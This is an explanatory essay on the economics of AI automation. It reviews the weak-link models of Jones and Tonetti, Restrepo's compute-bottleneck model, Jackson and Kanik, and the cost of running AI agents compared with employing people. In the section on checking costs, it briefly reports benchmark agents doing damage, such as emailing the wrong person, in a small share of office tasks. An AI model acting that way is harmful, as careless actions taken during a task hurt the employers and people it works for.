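Jones and Tonetti also look at the share of income earned by computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it as it got cheaper that its share of income would have risen sharply. The share rose during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is what one would expect with σ below 1.

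I would expect the same evidence to look different if computers had started doing many new kinds of work, because automation raises capital's share. It therefore supports a low σ for the tasks that computers already do, but is much weaker evidence about how many more they might take over. Extrapolation is also a problem, because the studies of capital and labour measure how firms respond to ordinary price changes, and the formula applies their results to an infinite change in productivity. As the change gets bigger, firms might find it harder to substitute one task for another, or they might redesign their products to need less of whatever was still scarce.

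### What past automation contributed

To measure the effect of past automation, Jones and Tonetti start from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that is left after counting the growth in machines and workers. In the American private business sector it grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. They split this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = h + (capital's share of income × m)

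Here h is the yearly improvement in people's work on the tasks they still do, plus anything that raises productivity on all tasks alike, and m is how much faster machines improve than people do.

Replacing a worker with a machine does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, whereas the worker would not have improved much.

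To find h, Jones and Tonetti first calculate that labour's effective contribution to output has grown 2.3 percent a year. Automation adds to this growth because when machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest and get more done on each. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, this accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 points of growth, which leaves about −0.1 for h, the rate at which people get better at their work. Capital's average share of income was 0.35, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce the 1.2 percent total.

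The gap is at least 3.2 points in every industry Jones and Tonetti study and reaches 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. These are minimum figures if firms tended to automate tasks that used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

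Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, compared with the actual 42 percent in 2023. Further improvements in machines would then hardly have mattered, and the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth. The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast even with far fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti accept may not be true.

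The automation rate is the weakest part of the method. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that each industry has needed since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do. They also had it estimate how far firms had automated each task in different years. The average estimate for private business rises from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The list leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, because their economic model treats new methods as new ways of doing old tasks.

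If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between the rates at which machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The private business data would then give almost no support to the claim that machines improve much faster than people at the task level. The result also depends on σ. At σ = 0.1, the gap is 2.2 points and the lost growth is 57 percent, while at σ = 0.5, the gap is 6.2 points and the lost growth is 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen.

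In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results. They also reported a gap of at least 5 points and the loss of essentially all productivity growth since 1950. Benjamin Jones and Liu, who infer automation from industry data instead of ChatGPT estimates, find that machines in American manufacturing have hardly become more productive at their tasks since 1960. Their method assumes that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth, so their finding isn't conclusive either. Automation has probably contributed a lot to past growth, but the 87 percent figure is far less certain than it looks.

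### Two simulated futures

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make machines much better and people slightly better, so firms automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same research spending produces a quarter as many new ideas.

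One simulation uses the 3.6-point gap measured for private business, to represent AI continuing the automation of the past 70 years. The other uses the 9.5-point gap from computer manufacturing, as if every machine in the economy improved as fast as computers have. Both start in 2020, with σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year at the tasks they do.

| | Like private business | Like computer manufacturing |
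|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with its old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

The 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline falls between the two columns. Jones and Tonetti regard the simulations as two extremes and expect the real transition to be a mixture of the two. In Jones's May slides, the slow path has barely changed, but the fast one reaches 13 percent growth instead of nearly 10.

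Each simulation has three variants, which differ in what happens to the last tasks. In one, machines eventually do all of them. In another, people always do 3 percent of them, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to keep for several decades include teaching a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and caring for someone with dementia at night.

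In the slow simulation, the three paths look almost identical for 75 years. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while permanent human tasks eventually pull growth down towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the fast simulation, the last tasks matter much sooner. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential work, because nothing else in the model stops growth from accelerating.

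In the intermediate variant, where the human share keeps shrinking, the long-run result depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself through research, automation and investment. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, growth in income per person settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ).

For private business Φ is 0.95, and population grows by 1 percent a year, so growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year. That is surprisingly high for a scenario meant to be gradual, and it is very sensitive to the inputs. With Φ at 0.9, growth would settle at 9 percent. In the January draft Φ was above 1, so growth exploded. The path over the next few decades changed much less between drafts. After forty years, income was 19 percent above its old trend in Jones and Tonetti's January draft and 13 percent above it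 in the March version. The model is therefore more informative about how slowly growth picks up than about its eventual rate.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones adds that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, while harm may come sooner. AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to total output and still help someone attack the financial system, because damaging one essential part is enough to cause harm. Although he expects a slow transition, Jones says in his slides that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

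### Objections to the model

Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that little in the model is specific to AI. He was responding to the January draft, but the features he criticises are still in the March version.

He objects that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, when in reality companies would have enormous incentives to work on whichever tasks were holding them back. *Data-Driven Automation* describes a similar mechanism. When tasks are complements, investment flows towards those that machines do badly, machines gather data on those tasks, and automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

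Jones and Tonetti could reply that these incentives are not new. Firms have always wanted to replace their most expensive workers, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. Tasks can also be hard to automate even when the incentive is strong. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which are still being developed more than twenty years after the 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The reply is weaker if AI makes engineers much better at solving such problems, since past data would not reflect that improvement.

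Coey also suggests treating AI workers as a separate input that firms can accumulate. This alone changes less than it seems to, because firms in the model can already accumulate machines, and AI workers could count as an especially productive kind. Adding more AI workers does not help with tasks they cannot do. They would transform the results if they were useful at nearly every task, as Hanson expected of brain emulations, because few weak links would remain. The important question is therefore how wide a range of tasks they can do, and modeling them as a separate input does not settle it.

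A related objection is that the model leaves out AI that improves itself. It has a single stock of ideas, so a better training method for AI counts the same as a better tractor. Faster progress in AI could make the gains from automating cognitive work arrive sooner, but it would not make them larger than the formula allows unless it also helped machines do the remaining tasks, for example by designing better robots.

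Coey also doubts that the parameters will stay at their past values, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. Even a modest change could alter the long-run result. If doubling the stock of ideas cut the yield of research to just over a third, instead of a quarter, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.14 and growth would eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti estimate the number of years until the explosion with a rough formula, 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth). With initial growth of 2 percent, a Φ of 1.14 gives more than three centuries. An explosion within 30 years would need a Φ of about 2.7, which is higher than the 2.06 in the computer simulation. A modest improvement in research would therefore not overturn the forecast for the coming decades, though a very large one might.

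His last objection is that the model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, so AI cannot make a nurse better at the parts of nursing that remain human. Jones and Tonetti would split the job into smaller tasks and count the AI's part as automated. That is consistent, but the rate at which people improve, 0.5 percent a year in the model, then depends partly on how tasks are defined, and Jones and Tonetti chose that number by introspection. If AI tools helped people improve by 2 percent a year at the work they kept, growth in the variant where some tasks are never automated would settle near 2 percent instead of 0.5.

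The blog Bayesian Investor challenges the model more directly. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. The author also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and expects the same pattern in physical work.

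The two simulations use the same elasticity, σ, yet by 2040 growth is below 2.5 percent in one and nearly 10 percent in the other, where machines improve faster and take over tasks sooner. This is evidence against Bayesian Investor's claim that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity and hardly at all from the automation rate. But the blog is right that a low σ no longer protects human work once machines can do every task that growth needs, and the full-automation variant gives the same result. The two sides disagree mostly about when that will happen. METR's evidence on the timing is indirect, since it covers work done on computers and not wiring or nursing.

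Even then, Bayesian Investor expects some weak links to remain after 2030, mostly in inputs such as energy. Restrepo's model similarly assumes that one input, computing power, stays scarce.

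## The case that computing power becomes the scarce input

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, studies a hypothetical economy in which people know how to automate every kind of work and computing power is the main remaining limit. In his model, essential tasks hold growth back only until there is enough compute to automate them. After that, output grows with compute, whatever happens to the human workforce.

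Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. According to Anthropic (2025), the council advises the company on AI's effects on jobs, growth and wider society. Anthropic sells the technology he is modelling, but his results are mathematical, so anyone can check how they follow from his assumptions.

### The two premises

The first premise is that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines in economic terms. For every kind of useful work, they know how to do it with some finite amount of compute. Each kind of work has its own compute cost, written α (alpha), which is the amount of compute that matches one person. The total amount of that work is then

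work done = people doing it + (compute assigned to it ÷ α).

α is the number of units of compute needed to do as much work as one person. It is infinite if nobody yet knows how to automate the work. Better algorithms lower α until it settles at a final value.

Restrepo includes physical work by assuming that computers can control machines, and he counts energy together with compute. He includes therapy and medical care by assuming that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. His example is an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He also assumes that AI systems need no human guidance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) differs on this last point and predicts rising wages for the scarce people who can check what AI produces.

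The second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose from 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ now, and that the eventual limit could be as high as 10⁵⁴. He takes this growth as given, so nobody in the model decides how many data centres to build.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

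A job that we know how to automate may still not be worth automating, because the same compute might produce more elsewhere. Restrepo divides work into two kinds to determine which jobs people keep.

Work is a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests energy, food, logistics and science as possible bottlenecks, and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics as possible supplementary work.

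This definition of a bottleneck is broader than the everyday meaning. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about the paper, Seth Benzell and Fradkin report that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented it wanted him to rename the term. Benzell suggests that, in the standard formula, work is a bottleneck if the elasticity of substitution σ is 1 or less and supplementary if σ is above 1. But Restrepo's definition also covers higher values. When σ is 2, output can grow without limit while human work stays fixed, but the value of one more unit of that work rises with the square root of output, so the work still counts as a bottleneck, as it does at any finite σ. In this model, the disagreement over whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6 therefore affects the length of the transition but not its final outcome.

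Restrepo proves that firms eventually automate every bottleneck. Spreading compute across all kinds of work would be enough to make output grow without limit, so an efficient economy must grow at least that much. If the amount of bottleneck work has to grow with output, people alone cannot supply enough of it, so compute must do the rest. If the value of that work instead rises without limit, a unit of compute will eventually be worth more there than in its current use, because adding compute to the same uses brings diminishing returns.

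### An economy with two tasks

Suppose an economy needs people or machines to generate electricity and to repair the grid. Output is the square root of the product of the two amounts of work, so both are bottlenecks. Each of the economy's 100 workers can do either task. Doing one worker's job takes one unit of compute in generation and four in repairs.

| Compute | Who does the work | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
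|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do both tasks | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | Compute generates, people repair | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | Compute generates, people repair | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | Compute does both, people help with repairs | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 40,000 | Compute does both, people help with repairs | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, output is 10 × √compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles output. Output depends on compute multiplied by human work, and wages rise because repairs become scarcer.

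Above 400 units, it pays to use compute for repairs as well. Each repair worker now frees exactly four units of compute for other uses, so the 100 workers are equivalent to 400 extra units. The economy divides this combined total equally between the two tasks, and output becomes

output = (compute + 400) ÷ 4.

People and compute now add to each other instead of multiplying. Removing all the workers would halve output at 400 units of compute but reduce it by only 1 percent at 40,000. Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to this.

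The general formula has the same form. When every kind of work is a bottleneck, output equals a constant A times the total of the available compute and the compute that people's work saves. A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, which is a quarter in this example. Supplementary work adds a term that stays bounded.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect jobs

The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage seems to contradict this. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to make. By the same reasoning, people might expect to keep doing grid repairs, since that is where their work saves the most compute.

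In the example, people concentrate on repairs, but compute does repairs too. If only people did repairs, output with 4,000 units of compute would be 632 instead of 1,100, and with 40,000 units it would be 2,000 instead of 10,100. The economy would have far more electricity than its grid could deliver. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's two-country example requires only one of the countries to specialise. A large country trading with a small one may make both goods and set their relative price. In this example, the stock of compute corresponds to the large country.

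*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that automation gives capital increasingly valuable uses, making it attractive to leave the remaining work to people, and that such forces have kept labour's share of income stable for over 200 years. In Restrepo's model, this opportunity cost keeps wages above zero but does not keep labour's share stable, because compute can grow without limit and the workforce cannot. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that comparative advantage leaves some human work valuable but implies nothing about how much that work pays.

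### What people can earn

Once firms have automated all bottlenecks, nobody will pay a worker more than the value of the compute that could do the same job. A worker's wage is therefore at most

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker,

where the compute refers to the most compute-intensive task that the worker can do. In the example, this is ¼ × 4, or 1. Skills that are hard for computers to match pay more, even if people find them easy.

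People in supplementary work earn less than this ceiling. Suppose listeners value a year of a musician's concerts at 3 units of output, and matching the concerts would take 20 units of compute. The same compute could produce 5 units in the power industry, so nobody automates the concerts. The musician earns 3, but that pay does not rise as the economy grows. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to below 12 units, automation would become worthwhile.

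For this reason, Restrepo considers it possible that much of today's work will never be automated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents this possibility as a prediction. The model does not include an estimate of how much work is supplementary.

Labour's share of income falls towards zero because total wages are bounded and compute is not. The share can be no higher than the compute needed to do all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all actual compute. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain, which Lichtenberg mistakes for the total for all human brains. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain, the world's computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold before this ceiling fell to half of income.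 At the 1980 to 2007 average of about 29 percent a year, that would take 44 to 62 years. Many jobs may need much less compute than a whole brain, which would shorten that time.

Labour's share may therefore not get close to its limit of zero in the next century. Benzell sees a more than 90 percent chance that the share falls by a very large amount within 100 years of AGI, but a less than 10 percent chance that it falls below 1 percent.

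### Growth that follows compute

Output is the sum of compute and a fixed amount of human work, so its growth rate approaches that of compute. If compute grows by 30 percent a year, output eventually does too, even with no other technological progress and a shrinking population.

Restrepo then assumes that compute can also do scientific research, with ideas again getting harder to find. On the standard estimate, technology advances a third as fast as research effort grows, so compute that grows by 30 percent a year can sustain technological progress of 10 percent a year. Output then grows by about 40 percent a year, with 30 points coming from more compute and 10 from using it better.

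Growth would be only 10 percent if all compute went to research and 30 percent if it all went to production, so the economy does best by dividing it. If people discount future welfare by 2 percent a year and value each percentage rise in income equally, Restrepo's formula gives a best long-run share of compute for science of about 24 percent. The share should be higher at first if technology lags behind what the available compute allows. Restrepo adds in his conference slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, that demand for compute from science and other valuable uses could keep AI out of much of the economy for some time.

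Automated science also changes the result for wages, because better technology makes each unit of compute more valuable. A worker still earns the value of the compute their work saves, so Restrepo's equations imply that wages would grow at the rate of technological progress, which is 10 percent a year in this example. Labour's share would still fall towards zero, because output would grow by 40 percent a year.

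Growth in this version is fast but steady, because compute grows at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. If owners instead reinvested a fixed share of output in chips, growth would keep accelerating as technology improved. Restrepo acknowledges that a growth explosion would require an explosion of compute, but his model cannot show whether one would happen. *GATE* (2025) does include the feedback from economic growth to investment in AI. Benzell argues that saving and reinvestment will determine growth once machines do everything. Fradkin replies that even steady exponential growth could be extremely fast.

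### Smooth and sudden changes in wages

The path to this economy depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If the algorithms already exist and compute is scarce, firms first automate the work that needs the least compute, and workers gradually move to their remaining tasks. Their wages may fall for a while, then rise as those tasks become scarcer, but the total paid in wages never falls. The table above shows such a path, with the wage staying at 0.5 and then rising to 1.

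Now suppose compute has already reached 4,000 units but nobody knows how to automate repairs. Repair workers are essential and very scarce, so they earn 3.2 each. When someone finds an algorithm for repairs, output jumps 74 percent, from 632 to 1,100, and the wage immediately falls by about two-thirds, to 1. The drop is larger if compute has grown further by the time the algorithm is found. With 40,000 units, the wage would fall from 10 to 1.

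A high and rising wage can thus mean that a job is hard to automate for now, but it gives little protection once that changes. Lichtenberg sees a similar pattern among American construction workers on data centres, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites, though that gap might simply reflect a building boom. In *Discussion*, their comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect a mixture of the two paths, with compute limiting some tasks and algorithms limiting others.

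### When people are needed to make AI

In Restrepo's model, compute becomes available without anyone having to produce it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume instead that workers produce AI. They divide workers into three groups. AI can replace the first group, such as customer service staff and routine coders. The second group, such as machine learning engineers, is needed to build AI but also useful elsewhere. People in the third group, such as nurses and teachers, are neither replaceable by AI nor needed to build it, but they benefit from a richer economy.

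AI competes directly with replaceable workers, so its price sets their wage, and both fall as AI becomes more productive. Builders earn more because AI companies and other employers compete for them. In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, the three groups are equally large and earn the same at first, and builders and replaceable workers contribute equally to making AI. By the time AI has fully replaced the replaceable workers in producing other goods, their wages are down 45 percent, builders' wages are up 65 percent and the third group's wages are up 10 percent. Output is up only 10 percent. From then on, all three wages rise with output, because the replaceable workers have moved into making AI. If AI can take over that work too, the wage gap keeps widening.

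Training replaceable workers to build AI would not narrow the gap between their wages and those of AI builders during the transition. More builders make AI cheaper to produce, which lowers the wages of the remaining replaceable workers in proportion. But the people who retrain earn more.

Labour's share of income stays at 100 percent in Jackson and Kanik's competitive model because the model has no other input. They note that if AI also requires scarce energy, land or equipment, the owners of those inputs receive some of the gains. Jackson and Kanik differ from Restrepo mainly on the work of building AI. Restrepo treats it as work like any other, which AI will learn to do, and the builders then lose their advantage. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the people who build AI remain essential even when AI helps to make AI. Their model therefore seems to better describe a period in which AI companies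 still depend on their engineers, and Restrepo's what might follow.

### Scarce materials, changing demand and today's workers

One of several objections Thompson and colleagues raise to Restrepo's model is that some work, such as professional sport, has value only because a person does it. This objection does little to weaken the model's conclusion about growth. They show that output can still grow without limit if AI automates a large enough set of tasks and the value of the tasks left to people stays bounded. In his slides, Restrepo replies that human art and sport would have to compete with AI entertainment, and that even a priceless art form would support rising wages for only a few people.

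A more serious objection is that returns to scale may not be constant. Doubling compute and labour may not double output, because other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may not double. If scarce natural resources always earned 5 percent of income and compute grew 30 percent a year, output would grow about 28 percent a year. The effect on wages is more important. Each new unit of compute would add slightly less output than the one before, so the value of the compute that a worker saves would keep falling. After a millionfold increase in compute, wages would be half what they were, unless better technology made up for it. If resources were much harder to replace, output itself could stop growing. Wages would still have a ceiling, but Restrepo's claim that it settles at a positive level would no longer hold.

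Constant returns may also fail on the demand side, because Restrepo uses the same function for production and consumer preferences. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things such as healthcare, education and entertainment. They may also want goods that confer status, or work they find fulfilling in itself. Labour's share could stay well above zero if this spending went to work that people insist other people do. It would still fall if people accepted AI doctors and teachers, so the objection depends on preferences that nobody has yet had much chance to observe.

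Thompson and colleagues are most doubtful about Restrepo's claim that AGI makes workers as a group better off. He argues that a representative group could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If that raised total output, an efficient economy would already be doing it, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as what the group would produce inside it. But he is comparing against an economy with no automation, and today's is already partly automated. In the two-task example, workers end up with a wage of 1, up from 0.5 without any compute but well below the 3.2 they earned just before the last algorithm arrived.

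The zone would also need land and materials, which may be worth more in the AI economy. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument then holds only for the sum of wages and income from those resources. A worker who owns no land could still end up worse off. Benzell adds that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because investing in AI would earn more. He still estimates about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

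The last objection is to the premise that compute will keep growing regardless of cost. Thompson and colleagues argue that if running AI costs far more than employing people and the cost falls slowly, the economy could settle at a point where compute stops growing and people still do some essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a similar result for physical tasks that need exceptionally large amounts of compute.

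## Whether the cost of running copies limits how far they replace people

Whether copies cost too much to replace people depends on the task. At current prices, AI is cheaper than people for some office work, but some long projects cost more to give to an AI than to an expert.

### What training adds to the price of a copy

Training a leading model is expensive, but the more copies a developer runs, the less training adds to the cost of each. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that includes running its models as well as training them. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on training and experiments and runs one million copies around the clock. This spending adds $2.28 to the cost of each hour a copy works. With 30 million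 copies, it adds less than 8 cents. The cost of training therefore limits how many companies can build a leading model but hardly affects whether a widely used model can replace people.

Running a copy costs money for as long as it works, because it occupies chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the computing power built from 2025 through 2027 ran agents, meaning copies that work through tasks by themselves. The estimate uses the prices that developers now charge businesses. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) estimates that all the computing power built in those years could run 30 to 60 million copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the low and high ends of the two ranges match, an hour of one copy's time costs about $50.

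That is close to a professional's wage, but the copy gets more done in an hour. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents took 88.3 percent less time than people on tasks that both completed, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. At that speed, $50 buys about 8.5 hours of human work, or about $6 per hour. The study used older models, so this is only a rough guide.

The price also seems to be well above the running cost. Anthropic has revenue of about $65 billion a year, by Stewart's figures, and spends close to $40 billion on compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used 44 percent of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If Anthropic divides its spending the same way, running models costs it about 27 cents per dollar of revenue, or $14 of the $50. Competition could then push prices down a long way before companies lost money on each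 copy.

### When a copy is cheaper than a person

An employer has to pay for more than the AI itself. Somebody may need to check the work, redo what went wrong and connect the system to the firm's software. Replacing a person saves money if

running + checking + correcting + integrating < cost of the person.

For the right-hand side, *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies the hourly wage by the hours the task takes and then by 1.3, to cover benefits such as health insurance and paid leave. On the left, correcting depends on the success rate. If a checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the task, the rule becomes

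running + checking + integrating < success rate × cost of the person.

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) gives prices and success rates for 24 models on 690 simulated office tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent of them at 35.5 cents per task, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.5 percent at 7.6 cents per task. We assume that a person earning $30 an hour needs five minutes for such a task, which costs the employer $3.25, and that checking takes one minute.

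| Cost per task | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the AI | 35.5¢ | 7.6¢ | – |
| Checking | 65¢ | 65¢ | – |
| Redoing failures | 7.5¢ | 14.6¢ | – |
| Total | $1.08 | $0.87 | $3.25 |

The AI is much cheaper than a person, and most of its cost is human time. If Gemini were free, the total would fall only from 87 cents to 80. Reliability has mattered much more than the price of computing. The best agent of 2024 completed 43 percent of the tasks, and at that rate the total would be $2.50 even if computing were free.

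The employer could save the 65 cents by not checking, but Claude did damage, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9 percent of tasks, and Gemini did in 2.9 percent. Checking therefore pays for itself if the average mistake costs more than about $34 with Claude or $22 with Gemini. Booking the wrong meeting room probably costs less than that, while sending a confidential file to a competitor probably costs far more.

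Integration is a fixed cost, so it favours large employers. If setting up and maintaining the system costs $100,000 a year, a firm using Claude needs about 46,000 of these tasks a year to break even, roughly the workload of two full-time employees. A bank would have many times that much of this work, while a dental practice would have too little to break even.

### Long tasks

The comparison is much less favourable for work that takes hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved more of them than any other model, but at by far the highest cost. Its computing cost averaged $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each task it failed. The total cost, including failures, was $838 per solved task. These figures imply that it solved a little under half of the tasks.

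At $97.50 an hour, including benefits, $838 pays for 8.6 hours of a software engineer's time, so GPT-6 Astra is cheaper only on tasks that would take the engineer longer than that. If the operator could tell at the start which tasks the model would fail and skip them, the threshold would fall to about one hour. Every model in the test spent between 83 and 99 percent of its budget on tasks it never solved, so reliably recognising attempts that will fail would save more than most price cuts.

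Failed attempts also account for most of the cost in *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write tasks for training other AI systems. Sessions averaged 41 to 48 minutes, but each usable task took 202 to 410 minutes of agent time because most of the work was not good enough. With more time per session, one model produced about three times as many usable tasks for 3.4 times the money, so each still cost about $12.

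Some agents are cheap but not good enough. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long document and spreadsheet tasks, all the agents cost much less than people but scored far lower. By the rule above, a very low success rate cancels out almost any saving.

### How fast prices are falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer one did so for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later.

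Other methods give slower rates of decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of constant performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and adds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the list price of constant capability fell by 71 percent a year. The average price customers paid fell by only 17 percent a year, so they took most of the improvement as better models.

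The third column below shows how long it would take a copy that costs ten times as much as a person to match the person's cost. The fourth shows this for a copy that costs a thousand times as much.

| Measure | Yearly fall | Tenfold fall takes | Thousandfold fall takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| The same, two years after AI first reaches it | 4.7-fold | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
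| List price of constant capability | 71% | 1.9 years | 5.6 years |
| Average price paid | 17% | 12 years | 37 years |

The first three rows are the better guide for a task whose requirements do not change, because an employer who needs invoices processed doesn't have to buy a model that can also prove theorems. But they rely on prices per benchmark question or per token (a small unit of text that AI systems read and write), not per finished piece of work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because token use by models that reason at length grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's estimates are also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Token prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52 percent, but leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changes that figure by 0.49 log points.

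These results are compatible. The newest models are used for harder tasks and run longer on them, which keeps the average bill high, while the performance available last year becomes very cheap. A task that AI can barely do today may therefore be expensive for a year or two and then cost almost nothing.

### Why firms may automate only part of a task

Before general-purpose models were good enough, a firm often had to build a system for each task. Maja Svanberg and co-authors studied this for visual tasks in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a computer vision system (software that interprets images) would have to be, then estimated the cost of building such a system and compared it with the wages it would save.

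Thompson and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks could save at most about $14,000 a year, too little to pay for the bakery's own system. Of the wages paid across the economy for visual tasks that AI could do, only 23 percent went to tasks that were worth automating at the costs of the time. The study also found that human labour would remain cheaper in some uses for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

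Costs that halve every year fall a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. A task can stay too expensive for that long only if each firm pays for its own system and has very little work for it. That was a reasonable assumption about computer vision in 2024, but it poorly describes a general model that the bakery can rent by the minute. At the 13-fold annual decline Roodman and Bye measured, costs fall a thousandfold in less than three years. The bakery would still need to pay for a camera and its installation, and those costs are not falling that fast.

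A newer paper by some of the same researchers, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), lets firms automate part of a task instead of all or none of it. Firms choose how accurate a system to buy, and people do whatever it cannot resolve. The paper applies this model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find the accuracy each task requires. When each firm had to pay for its own system, the work worth automating accounted for only about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and mostly through partial automation. When one system could serve every firm with the same task, the share rose substantially, and firms that adopted the system typically automated most of the task.

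Partial automation is attractive because AI gets more expensive as it becomes more accurate. For example, if people do $100 worth of a task, halving their share would save $50 in labor but might quadruple the cost of the AI.

| Share left to people | Cost of AI | Total cost | Total if AI becomes 64 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | $21 | $20.02 |
| 10% | $4 | $14 | $10.06 |
| 5% | $16 | $21 | $5.25 |
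| 2.5% | $64 | $66.50 | $3.50 |
| 1.25% | $256 | $257.25 | $5.25 |

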